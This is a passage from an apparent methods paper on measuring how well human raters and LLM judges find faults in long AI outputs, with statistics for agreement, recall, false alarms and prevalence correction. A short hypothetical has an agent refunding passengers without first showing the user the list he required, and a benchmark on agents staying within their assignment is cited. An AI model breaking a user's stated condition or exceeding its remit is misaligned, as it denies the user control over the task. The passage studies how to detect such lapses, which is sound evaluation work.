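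With only one human annotator, we can't tell whether other people would label as late. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' students, the annotator didn't know which runs had failed and so couldn't start from a failure and look for its cause. Four language models used as judges did no better, placing 7 of their 162 labels at the largest loss, so late or misplaced labels aren't unique to this annotator.

The reruns aren't a perfect standard either. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their whole procedure, it identified the same step as the largest loss only 28% of the time. The point of no return is more reliable, but it depends on the agent and how many steps the agent has left. A more capable agent might recover from a position where this one almost never does.

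The annotator looks for the first step that the agent should have known was wrong, while the reruns measure how each step affects the agent's chance of success. A real mistake may have no effect on the outcome because the agent nearly always notices it and recovers, whereas an earlier step that was reasonable at the time may send the agent in a direction from which it seldom returns. A late label may therefore correctly mark the agent's first avoidable mistake and still be a poor guide to where someone should restart the run.

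### One step or a stretch of steps

A failure may have no single root step, so a rater asked to name one may have no good answer. Shen and colleagues called a failure sudden if a single drop in the agent's chance of success made up at least half of the total loss. By that measure, 17 of the 47 failures were sudden and 30 were gradual. In one of the gradual failures, no single step would have been a good answer. The agent succeeded in 6 of 8 continuations from step 5, and its chances then fell over about twenty steps as it pursued a wrong explanation of the bug. The largest single drop made up a fifth of the total. The human annotator chose step 30 for this run, and the language models chose steps 7 and 34.

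The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and noise in the estimates can make a sudden failure look gradual. Some gradual losses may also come from the agent running out of steps. Even so, many of these failures had no single step that accounted for most of the loss, and careful raters who have to choose one will often choose different steps.

Raters could mark an interval instead. It would start at the first error that contributed to the failure and end at the step after which the run was past saving. For a sudden failure, both could be the same step. In Piet's run, the two raters might mark steps 2 to 5 and steps 3 to 5, since they disagree about the search but both accept that the refunds settled the matter. The overlap between two intervals is

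overlap = steps in both intervals / steps in either interval,

which here is 3/4. With single labels, the same two raters would count as disagreeing completely.

Accepting labels that are close together wouldn't achieve this, since so many of Zhang and colleagues' pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Some of those students may have been marking different ends of the same failure, one the error and the other its first visible sign. In Hu and colleagues' study, the two were typically 17 steps apart. If the students were marking different ends, asking each of them for both would show that they agreed about what happened. If their intervals don't overlap, they probably disagree about the cause.

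Two raters who each mark nearly the whole run will overlap almost perfectly, but intervals that wide aren't useful. An evaluator should therefore report the typical interval length along with the overlap, and ask each rater to name the most important step within the interval so that programmers have somewhere to start. Nobody seems to have tested whether raters agree better on intervals than on steps in long runs. An evaluator could easily check this by asking for both on the same fifty runs.

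### Whether the agent kept to its instructions

Neither a verdict on success nor a root step shows whether the agent followed its instructions throughout. If the agent had refunded the right passengers without showing Piet the list, the run would have achieved its aim and there would be no failure to trace, but the agent would have ignored the one condition he set. Root-step labels also leave out errors that the agent repaired, even if the repair doesn't undo the error, as when an agent emails a customer too early and then apologises.

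Some definitions of success deliberately ignore how the agent reached the result. Under the judging rules in Hu and colleagues' study, a criterion that names a particular program is still met if the agent gets the same result another way. This makes sense when the user cares only about the result. But if Piet says that refunds must go through the accounts program so that his bookkeeper can see them, a verdict under those rules wouldn't show whether the agent had obeyed.

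Qi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on agreement. Their annotators classified each root error by whether it contradicted the task instructions, something earlier in the run, or another part of the same step. Fleiss' kappa for this classification was 0.41 for the customer-service runs and 0.38 for the coding runs, well below the values for identifying the root step. The annotators classified only one error per run, all in failed runs, so these values don't measure how well people check a whole run against its instructions.

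The categories may cause some of the disagreement. The refunds in Piet's run contradict his instructions, because he asked for the passengers of 3 April. They also contradict the sailing's record, which the agent had already seen. A rater could defend either category. Annotators who chose different root steps may also have been classifying different errors.

Raters would have an easier task if they checked one instruction at a time. For "show me the list before you refund anyone", a rater can search the record for every refund and look for Piet's approval before it, which may mean reading only five or six steps in a run of 200. An instruction such as "ask me if anything is unclear" is harder to check, because the agent breaches it by not asking, and a search can't find a missing question. The rater has to read the whole run and decide whether the agent should have asked about the word "completed"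 at step 3.

For each instruction, the rating form should ask whether the agent broke it, at which step, and whether the agent later corrected the mistake. The evaluator can plant breaches in a copy of the record, for instance by moving a required approval so that it comes after the refunds, and measure the share that raters catch. The number of steps between the instruction and the breach should vary, because a rater who notices a breach ten steps after the instruction may miss the same breach after two hundred.

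## Choosing raters and the help they are given

The studies described so far used online workers, students, novelists, programmers and the researchers themselves as raters. Some also gave raters help, such as summaries or suspected faults from a language model. This help can lead raters to more faults, but it can also make them agree simply because they all saw the same suggestion.

### Crowd workers and experts

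Many early evaluations of generated stories relied on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) compared such workers with English teachers. The teachers' scores separated a model's stories from human-written ones, but the workers' scores did not, even after strict screening. The workers did better when they saw a human-written text next to the model's. Their main problem may have been haste rather than lack of skill. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recall that the workers spent only seconds on long texts before rating them.

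Experts also need time. The two novelists who found about 14% of planted errors worked so quickly that their result doesn't show what a professional can find at a normal reading pace.

Domain knowledge matters most when recognizing a fault requires information that isn't in the output. A maintainer of the ferry program knows it already has a routine for rounding refunds and would notice a second one, whereas a rater new to the program would have to search for the first. But the maintainer has no obvious advantage in remembering a detail from 9,000 words earlier in a story.

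### Frequent users of AI

Russell and colleagues showed freelancers articles averaging about 730 words and asked whether a person or a language model had written each one. Five of the freelancers regularly used language models for writing work such as editing. On the first 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, these five recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. Four others recognised 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. One of those four used AI every day, though not for writing.

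The 92.7% is probably too high for frequent users in general, because the researchers chose the five partly by their scores on those same articles. They started with one person who had done very well and recruited ten more with similar backgrounds. Five of the ten passed a short test, and four of those then judged at least 90% of the 60 articles correctly. On four later sets of new articles, the five experts averaged 85.5%, with about 6% false alarms.

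One of the five raters treated informal wording as a sign of a human author, and recognised only 17% of the articles by a newer model, o1-pro, as AI-generated and none of those o1-pro was told to disguise. The majority vote of the five was still wrong on just 1 of 300 articles, because they seldom made mistakes on the same article.

The experts also explained each decision. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into 15 categories that the researchers had defined, and one explanation could fall into several. These six are the most useful for judging whether the experts looked at structure:

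| Cue | Share of explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Words that models overuse, such as "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Lists that always have three items |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every quoted expert talks the same way |
| Conclusions | 13.1% | A tidy, optimistic summary |
| Introductions | 7.3% | A generic opening |
| Factual accuracy | 7.2% | A wrong name for a skating move |

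None of the 15 categories covers whether distant parts of an article fit together. Conclusions come closest, but the experts objected to their repetitive, cheerful style, which a reader can recognise without checking whether the conclusion follows from the rest. Some experts did notice patterns across a whole article, such as quotations that always came at the end of a paragraph. Those patterns are repeated, whereas a reader has to remember a single fact to catch Marta driving across the burned bridge. Frequent AI users are therefore a good choice for recognising a model's style, but nobody has shown that they are better at finding contradictions.

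The experts got through 8 to 12 articles an hour and earned an average of $2.82 per article, including bonuses. At the same rates per word, one reading of a 9,000-word story would take 1 to 1.5 hours and cost about $35. These estimates include time to write an explanation, which Russell and colleagues required partly to make sure the experts had read the text.

Annotators had a week to finish a batch of 60 articles, which took six to eight hours. That probably limited fatigue, though the researchers don't report measuring it. An evaluator could measure fatigue by planting similar faults in the first and last outputs of a session and swapping those two outputs for half the raters.

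### Testing raters before hiring them

Job title and frequent AI use are weak guides to whether someone notices structural faults, so it makes sense to test candidates on outputs with planted faults. The test should also include outputs without faults, or a candidate who objects to everything will pass.

The chosen raters' scores on the hiring test will overstate how good they are. Suppose every candidate judges 70% of stories correctly, and the evaluator hires those who get at least 8 out of 10. Those hired will average about 85% on the test through luck, but only 70% on the next set of stories. The evaluator therefore needs to test them on new stories to estimate how well they perform.

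Such a test takes a long time when the outputs are long, since reading ten 9,000-word stories takes more than six hours. A faster approach would be to start with a few two-page stories, which should eliminate people who don't read carefully, and then give the remaining candidates two or three long ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who do well on two-page stories also do well on forty-page ones, so the test should still include long stories.

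### Fact tables, search and summaries

There is little direct evidence on which reading aids help human raters with long outputs. When Krishna and colleagues highlighted relevant source sentences, raters were no more accurate. Wan and Chen tested several aids, but they gave them to a language model writing stories, not to human raters. Their full system keeps records of characters, past events and unresolved promises, and lets the model search, reread and correct earlier chapters. They had the model write 20,000-word stories with each kind of help removed in turn, and an LLM judge counted the contradictions.

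| Help available to the writing model | Contradictions reported per 10,000 words checked |
|---|---|
| Records and access to earlier chapters | 8.35 |
| Access to earlier chapters, no records | 9.40 |
| Records, no access to earlier chapters | 9.79 |
| A running summary only | 10.92 |

A human reader may not benefit in the same way, but the running summary's main weakness would affect people too. The model rewrites the summary after every chapter, so details that seemed minor at the time are lost and exact facts can change between versions. A fact table for raters should therefore quote the original wording and give its location, for example "the bridge at Orrin burned down in March", chapter 1.

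Such a table can stay short. At 100,000 words, Wan and Chen's records held about 12 characters, 9 unresolved promises and between 120 and 160 past events. A rater could read through the table before each chapter, but may then check only the facts in it, and the table may omit one that matters. Raters should therefore also be able to search the full text, which helps once they suspect a problem.

### AI critiques and marked faults

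The best-known experiments on giving raters AI help used much shorter outputs. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had people look for flaws in summaries, and those given a language model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those without them.

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. In both experiments, people found more flaws when they had help.

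With long outputs, the gain from a checker's marks depends on whether raters keep reading the unmarked text. Li and colleagues' checker found 55% of planted errors with a precision of 88%. At those rates, it would mark 55 of every 100 real faults, along with about 7 passages that are fine. Suppose a rater checks these marks, rightly accepting 50 of the 55 and wrongly accepting 2 of the 7. The table shows how many of the 100 faults this rater would find if they find 14% of faults unaided, and how many if they find 64%.

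| Rater's own recall | No help | Checks only the marks | Checks the marks and reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 14 | 50 | 56 |
| 64% | 64 | 50 | 79 |

The calculation assumes that the faults the checker missed are no harder for people to find than the others. The strong reader finds fewer faults than before if the marks replace reading, but the weak reader improves a lot whether the marks replace reading or add to it. The checker also adds two false alarms to each reader's results.

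An evaluator could test this by giving the same long outputs to three groups of raters. One group would read without marks, one would check only the marks, and one would check the marks and also read the rest of the text. The evaluator should report recall and false alarms for each group, and count separately the planted faults that the checker missed. If raters with marks find fewer of those faults than raters without them, the marks are drawing attention away from the rest of the text. No such comparison appears to exist for outputs of tens of thousands of words.

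### The pull of a suggested answer

A suggested answer can influence a rater's judgement even when the rater means to decide independently. Psychologists call this anchoring. It is a particular problem for agreement statistics, because two raters who see the same suggestion may both move towards it.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents, averaging about 35 steps. For each of the 1,184 failures, annotators marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence. Two people then reviewed each complete run, verified the evidence and settled every label. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels.

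These values are much higher than the 40.3% agreement on root steps among Zhang and colleagues' students. The runs were also much shorter, and the draft's evidence may have helped people find the right answer. But a shared draft can produce high agreement without improving accuracy. Suppose two annotators working alone choose the same step in 40% of runs, and the model's draft matches each annotator's choice just as often. If each annotator independently accepts the draft in 80% of runs, they both accept it, and so agree, in 64% of runs. In the remaining 36%, they agree 40% of the time. Total agreement rises to 78%, although neither annotator has become better at finding the error.

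Zhao and colleagues' annotators were told to check everything, so they may have accepted far fewer drafts than this. An evaluator can measure a draft's influence directly by giving some annotators no draft and others a draft that names a wrong step. If 25% of annotators with the draft choose that step and 3% of those without it do, the draft raises the rate by about 22 percentage points.

Very long runs take a lot of time to annotate without help. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents, averaging 65,100 tokens, or roughly 42,000 words. At 240 words a minute, reading one run would take almost three hours, and four annotators sharing the runs would each need about 23 working weeks to read everything. Instead, a language model proposed regions that might contain the critical error and gave its reasons. One annotator labelled each run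 by verifying, correcting or discarding these proposals.

An annotator can easily reject a bad proposal, but is less likely to find an error that the model did not propose. The resulting labels are used to score automatic auditors. Liang and colleagues' own system, running on GPT-5.5, chose the labelled step in 44.9% of runs. If the proposing model overlooks a certain kind of error, the labels may omit it too, and an auditor that also overlooks it will not be scored lower. To check for this, a few people could annotate a random sample of runs in full without seeing any proposals.

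Telling raters to ignore a suggestion is weak protection against its influence. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) describe their human reviewers as blind to an LLM judge's verdicts, but also report that they included the verdict in each reviewer's file and told reviewers to ignore it at first. It is safer to keep the verdict in a separate file until the rater has submitted an answer. The rater can then revise the answer, and the evaluator keeps both versions.

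### How many contradictions a judge reports

An LLM judge can read a novel in minutes without getting tired, but it may not list every fault in a text that long. Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Pro look for contradictions in complete stories of three lengths, all from an early version of their system.

| Words per story | Contradictions reported per story | Number expected if reports rose in proportion to length |
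|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 18.5 |

The longest stories were five times as long as the shortest but had only two and a half times as many reported contradictions. A longer story has more chances to contradict itself, so we would expect contradictions to increase at least in proportion to length. Wan and Chen conclude that the judge can't list all the contradictions in the longer stories. Those stories could also have been more consistent for their length, but Wan and Chen's next result makes that less likely.

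They changed the task so that the judge read the whole story but reported only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words. For 100,000-word stories by the finished system, the judge then reported 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 0.9 for the early version under the old instructions. The system had changed in between, but the finished version is unlikely to have made eight times as many errors. A count for a complete novel therefore probably misses most of the contradictions the same judge would report if it read the novel section by section.

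This limit on listing errors is separate from the ability to connect distant passages. In the planted-fault test described earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro connected conspicuously contradictory statements even when they were about 101,000 words apart. A weaker judge in an earlier trial fell from 93% on the shorter stories to 53% on those of 50,000 and 100,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also reported the kind of contradiction it was looking for in 6 of 24 control stories, where the inserted statements were compatible. An evaluator therefore has to test each judge at the length it will be judging, using sound texts as well as faulty ones.

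### Where people and the judge disagree

Badave and colleagues compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on runs in which several agents monitored industrial equipment. The reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run. In 176 of 224 runs, they agreed with the judge on whether the run contained any unsupported claim or action (kappa = 0.456).

Agreement was much lower on the two kinds of fault closest to long-horizon coherence. Kappa was 0.211 for logical errors, where a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, and 0.176 for referential errors, where an agent refers to something absent from the earlier record, such as a result it never obtained. The reviewers found logical errors in 21 runs, but the judge reported them in only 4 of those runs and in 6 others. The reviewers and the judge still gave the same answer on logical errors for about 90% of all runs, because most runs had none,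 so percentage agreement would have hidden the problem.

Badave and colleagues conclude that people still need to review runs for these errors. That is sensible, but the comparison doesn't establish whether the reviewer or the judge was right in each case. Only one person's labels were compared with the judge's in each run, and earlier studies found that people also disagree with each other when they classify agents' errors. The reviewers' files contained the judge's verdicts, and if reviewers looked at them, agreement might have been even lower without them.

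### Checking only what the judge flagged

Researchers often validate an automated judge by asking people whether its reports are correct. Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026), in *From Personas to Plot*, did this for stories of 20 and 100 pages, the longer of which had 50,000 to 60,000 words. Two language models acted as editors and wrote critical notes on each story. The researchers checked a sample of 160 notes from each model against the relevant part of the story, without knowing which model had written the note or which system had written the story. They agreed with 85.0% of one model's notes and 82.5% of the other's.

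These figures estimate precision. They say nothing about recall, because every item in the sample was something a model had already flagged. Suppose a judge makes 40 reports about a story and 34 are correct:

| Real faults in the story | Correct reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 of 40 | 85% | 85% |
| 340 | 34 of 40 | 85% | 10% |

People who check only the 40 reports will see the same thing in both cases. Wan and Chen found a real example when they checked by hand every report on 20 stories of 10,000 words. One set of instructions told the judge to check the text after a marker that was missing from the story, while the other marked every chapter. Precision was about the same, but of the confirmed errors found with either set, the judge found only 38% with the first and 91% with the second.

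Ho and colleagues treat fewer notes as a sign of a better story, but the share of mistakes the models catch is unknown. A system could therefore get a lower count by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that the models overlook. The counts also can't show whether longer stories have more faults. For each of the four systems compared, the average count differed by no more than 12% between 20 and 100 pages, partly because the models commented on the whole story, five random sections and five random sentences at both lengths.

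To estimate a judge's recall, people have to examine text that the judge left unmarked. An evaluator could pick chapters at random and ask readers to list any contradictions in them. The readers would read the story up to the end of each chapter, without seeing the judge's reports. For a chapter halfway through a 100,000-word novel, the reading takes about three and a half hours. The readers will miss some contradictions too, so the estimate covers only those that people can find.

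## Measuring raters' errors and correcting the result

Raters overlook some faults and report others that don't exist, so the share of stories they flag differs from the share that is faulty. Epidemiologists correct for the same problem in medical screening tests by measuring how often a test errs. An evaluator can do the same with raters by having them judge stories whose faults are already known.

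### Building the calibration set

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many of a system's 9,000-word stories contradict themselves. The evaluator builds a calibration set from 400 other stories by the same system, planting one contradiction in each of 200 and keeping the other 200 free of contradictions. The conflicting passages are about 100, 1,000, 3,000 or 6,000 words apart, with 50 stories at each distance. For code, the distance could be the number of files between the conflicting parts, and for an agent's run, the number of steps.

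The later passage should stay in the same place at every distance while the earlier one moves. For example, Marta always drives across the bridge near word 7,500, and only the sentence about the fire changes position. Otherwise, raters might miss more of the distant contradictions because those came later in the story, when the raters were tired. As in the order test, the stories without contradictions need a similar edit, such as a fire that destroys a mill instead of the bridge.

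The stories treated as sound also need checking for contradictions that no one inserted on purpose. If 10% of them contained one that the evaluator had missed, the measured false alarm rate of raters like the FlawedFictions students would rise from 12% to about 17%.

Raters shouldn't know how many stories are faulty, because people search differently when they expect to find little. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people searching images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians missed cancers when 1% of cases had cancer that they found when half did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that false alarms usually fall when targets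 are rare, because searchers become more reluctant to report anything. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare targets, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. No comparable experiment with readers of long stories appears to exist.

Most attempts to fix this problem haven't worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven, and only occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. They also increased false alarms. An evaluator can work around the problem by mixing the calibration stories in with the stories to be scored and giving no feedback, so that any effect of the mixture on raters' caution is the same for both sets.

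### From flagged stories to faulty stories

Raters flag some faulty stories correctly and some sound ones wrongly, so

observed rate = recall × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Subtracting the false alarm rate from both sides gives

observed rate − false alarm rate = true rate × (recall − false alarm rate),

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate).

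Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and researchers now often apply it to LLM judges. It works for any yes-or-no verdict, so a coherence score from 1 to 5 first needs a cut-off, such as counting 1s and 2s as reports of a fault.

The FlawedFictions students had a recall of 0.64 and a false alarm rate of about 0.12. The table shows what raters with these error rates would report about two systems.

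| Stories that are faulty | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| 40% | 25.6% | 7.2% | 32.8% |

The raters' errors shrink the real gap of 20 percentage points to about 10, because recall minus the false alarm rate is 0.52. The formula recovers the true rates: (0.224 − 0.12) / 0.52 is 20%, and (0.328 − 0.12) / 0.52 is 40%. The measured rate for the better system (22.4%) is close to the true rate (20%) only because the raters' false alarms (9.6% of all stories) roughly offset the faulty stories they missed (7.2%). The two kinds of error would cancel exactly at a true rate of 25%.

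All the rates in the formula must refer to the same unit. A rater who catches 64% of stories with one contradiction would catch about 87% of stories with two, if the chance of noticing each contradiction is independent of the other. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines an LLM judge of transaction agents, combines a recall measured for types of fault with a fault rate counted in conversational turns. It therefore presents its corrected figures only as a rough illustration.

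### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Dividing by 0.52 nearly doubles the gap between the systems, but it nearly doubles the sampling error as well. The error rates are also estimates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula that includes both sources of uncertainty. With observed rate p, true rate t, recall R and false alarm rate F,

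variance = [p(1 − p)/n + t²R(1 − R)/m + (1 − t)²F(1 − F)/k] / (R − F)²,

where n is the number of stories scored, m the number of faulty calibration stories and k the number of sound ones. For the system with faults in 40% of its stories, the 95% margins are as follows.

| Stories scored | Calibration stories (faulty + sound) | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 + 25 | ±27 |
| 400 | 25 + 25 | ±22 |
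| 100 | 200 + 200 | ±19 |
| 400 | 200 + 200 | ±11 |

A calibration set the size of the students' 50 stories is too small. Reading the larger set would take about 250 hours at 240 words a minute.

When faults are rare, the calibration stories without faults matter most because they measure the false alarm rate. In Edwards and colleagues' example, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false alarm rate, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggest starting with a small pilot, perhaps ten faulty and ten sound items, and using its error rates to decide the mix for the remaining calibration items. With the students'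 error rates and a true fault rate of 20%, about a quarter of the calibration stories should be faulty. An evaluator who also wants to measure recall at several distances will need more faulty stories.

The formula can produce impossible answers. Suppose raters have a recall of 64% and a false alarm rate of 12% in a calibration set where half the stories are faulty. In ordinary work, where 10% are faulty, they become more cautious. Their recall falls to 40% and their false alarm rate to 4%, so they flag 7.6% of the stories. Correcting that figure with the calibration error rates gives an estimate that −8% of the stories are faulty. A slightly negative estimate may be due to chance, but a clearly negative one means that the error rates don't apply to the stories being scored.

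A result of zero needs the same care. If a rater catches only 14% of faulty stories and never flags a sound one, finding no faults in 50 stories is still compatible with a true rate of about 42%.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the simplest confidence intervals for the corrected rate perform poorly. Lee and colleagues offer an adjusted version for small calibration sets. Evaluators can also resample their data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes 10,000 rounds of redrawing whole papers, along with new values for the judge's error rates. Evaluators of stories would redraw whole stories, because several judgements of one story aren't independent.

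### Different distances and different systems

Suppose raters flag 121 of a system's 400 stories, and other people check the passages the raters objected to and confirm 92 of the reports. A single average recall can mislead if raters miss distant contradictions more often than nearby ones.

| Words between the passages | Planted faults found | Confirmed reports | Estimated faulty stories |
|---|---|---|---|
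| 100 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 12 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 35 of 50 (70%) | 21 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 | 50 |
| 6,000 | 23 of 50 (46%) | 29 | 63 |
| Total | 128 of 200 (64%) | 92 | 158 |

The last column divides the confirmed reports by the recall at each distance, on the assumption that each faulty story has one contradiction. These estimates add up to 158 faulty stories, or about 40%. The general formula with an average recall of 64% gives only 35%, because that average is right only if the system's contradictions are spread evenly over the four distances.

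Having checkers confirm each report removes the false alarms, so the calculation no longer needs the false alarm rate. This usually narrows the margin of error, and judging a pair of passages takes far less time than searching a story. But the result depends on the checkers being right.

Raters' error rates can also differ between systems. Suppose system A writes plain prose and has faults in 30% of its stories, while system B writes polished prose and has faults in 40%. Raters make errors at the students' rates on A's stories, but on B's their recall is 40% and their false alarm rate is 5%. They flag 28% of A's stories and 19% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both figures with the error rates for A, the estimates are 30% for A and 13% for B, so B, the worse system, appears to have less than half A's rate of faulty stories.

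Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that an LLM judge can have different error rates on different models' answers. On biology questions, one judge's recall minus its false alarm rate was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for another. At least one comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring recall minus the false alarm rate separately for each system before sharing any calibration between them. For long stories, that means planting faults in every system's work, which takes a lot of work but is hard to avoid when the systems write in noticeably different styles.

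### What three raters add

If three raters err independently and each has recall r, the chance that at least two catch a fault is 3r²(1 − r) + r³. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)³. The same formulas apply to false alarms. With 0.64 and 0.12 as a single rater's error rates, they give these results.

| A story counts as faulty if | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, working alone, reports a fault | 0.64 | 0.12 |
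| At least two of three report one | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Any of three reports one | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Flagging a story when even one rater reports a fault makes sense if someone will check each report, as an editor would before publication. Without that check, the method works badly for rare faults because most flagged stories are sound. If 5% of stories are faulty, only about 14% of the flagged ones are. Requiring a majority vote mainly reduces these false alarms.

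Spending the budget on one reading each of more stories can give a more precise estimate of a system's fault rate than paying for three readings of each story. For a system with faults in 40% of its stories, one reading each of 300 stories gives a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, if the raters' error rates are well established. Three readings each of 100 stories, decided by majority, give about ±14 points. Extra raters are more useful when the evaluator needs a verdict on a particular story.

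These figures also assume that raters miss different faults. Li and colleagues' novelists found few contradictions in details such as eye colour and names, which suggests that some faults escape most readers. Suppose nobody notices 30% of the faults, and each rater catches about 91% of the others. Each rater still finds 64% of all faults, but three raters together find 70% instead of 95%, and a hundred raters would also find only 70%.

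The calibration set can reveal such blind spots. If the raters' errors were independent, all three would miss the same fault about 5 times in 100 planted faults, but in this example they would do so about 30 times. Measuring the majority vote's recall and false alarm rate directly is therefore safer than calculating them from the raters' individual results.

### Two readers and 684 judgements

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which presents a memory system for writing long fiction, includes a rare test in which two people independently read each long story. The test used 36 stories and four readers, all native English speakers with backgrounds in narrative analysis. The readers marked which of 19 types of consistency error each story contained and quoted the evidence. The published error densities imply that the stories with confirmed errors were about 8,700 words long.

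The 36 stories and 19 error types make 684 pairs.

| | Second reader marked an error | Second reader marked none |
|---|---|---|
| First reader marked an error | 7 | 5 |
| First reader marked none | 6 | 666 |

The readers agreed on 673 of the 684 pairs, or 98.4%. But they would have agreed on about 96.4% by chance because both marked so few errors, so kappa is (0.984 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964), or about 0.55. Positive agreement, which leaves out the pairs that neither reader marked, is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks, here 14/25, or 56%.

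Overlap between readers can also provide an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Here the second reader found 7 of the first reader's 12 errors. If the second reader finds the same share of all errors, the 13 that this reader marked imply a total of

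12 × 13 / 7 ≈ 22.

The two readers marked 18 pairs between them, so they would have missed about four.

But a coordinator who reviewed the labels kept only five. In the coordinator's judgement, then, at least 13 of the 18 reported errors were false alarms, and the estimate of 22 mostly counts things that readers mistook for errors. The coordinator rejected at least two labels that both readers had given, which is puzzling because the coordinator's stated job was to settle disagreements.

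Capture–recapture undercounts faults when raters share blind spots, even if every report is accurate. In the earlier example, two raters would each find 64 of 100 faults and have about 58.5 in common, so the method would estimate a total of 70 and miss the 30 faults that nobody notices. Applied to confirmed reports, it gives a rough minimum at best.

The five remaining labels were then used to score an LLM judge, which reported eight errors and matched four of the five. With only five labeled errors, its true recall could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. If the judge reported a real error that both readers had missed, it would have been counted as a false alarm. A calibration set avoids this problem because the evaluator knows where the planted faults are, whether or not any reader finds them.

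### Planted faults and natural ones

The main objection to this method is that raters may notice planted faults at a different rate from natural ones. Planted faults can be easier to notice. Ahuja and colleagues, for example, kept only contradictions that a model and a majority of human checkers accepted, so their set leaves out the doubtful cases that occur in real stories. An editor can also make planted faults too hard to notice by changing trivial details or removing every later consequence of the altered fact.

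The table shows how much this matters for the two systems, with the false alarm rate still at 12%. Raters flagged 22.4% of one system's stories and 32.8% of the other's.

| Recall on natural faults | Corrected rate, better system | Corrected rate, worse system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 55% |
| 64% | 20% | 40% |
| 80% | 15% | 31% |

The rates change considerably, but the worse system always has twice as many faulty stories, because both calculations divide by the same number. A comparison can therefore hold even if the recall estimated from planted faults is wrong, as long as it is off by the same amount for both systems. The comparison is less robust to a wrong false alarm rate. If unnoticed faults in the sound stories raise that rate from 12% to 17%, the corrected rates become 11% and 34%, and the worse system appears to have three times as many faulty stories.

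Evaluators can plant faults modelled on contradictions collected from the system's own stories. They can also use one of those stories as the faulty version and a repaired copy as the sound one. Different raters should read the two versions.

Somebody has already found the natural faults in such a collection, so they are probably easier to find than average. A slower search of a few stories, using fact tables, several readers and an LLM judge working section by section, should find some of the harder ones. The evaluator can then compare ordinary raters' recall on these faults with their recall on planted faults at similar distances. If the recall figures clearly differ, the evaluator should report the corrected rate calculated with each.

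### A reporting checklist

*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, treats the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected rate as a check on how much the judge's errors matter. Reports of human evaluations should also give both rates. If the calibration set is small or comes from other systems, the uncorrected rate should be reported first. The examples below continue the invented study of 400 stories.

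| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Outputs and their length | 400 stories by one system, about 9,000 words each |
| Raters and what they knew | One reader per story, told that a story might contradict itself but not how many did |
| Calibration set | 200 faulty and 200 sound stories by the same system, mixed with the scored stories |
| Origin of the planted faults | Modelled on contradictions in the system's own stories |
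| Recall at each distance, with counts | 40, 35, 30 and 23 of 50, from the shortest distance to the longest |
| False alarms, with counts | 24 of 200 sound stories (12%) |
| Agreement, if several raters read each story | All four counts, kappa and positive agreement |
| Pooling rule, if any | None, or the measured recall and false alarm rate of the majority vote |
| Uncorrected result | 121 of 400 stories flagged (30%), 92 reports confirmed |
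| Corrected result with its uncertainty | About 40% faulty, 95% interval 30% to 49% |
| Result if natural faults differ from planted ones | 34% if recall is ten points higher at every distance, 48% if it is ten points lower |
| Comparisons between systems | Separate error rates for each system, or evidence that they are similar |
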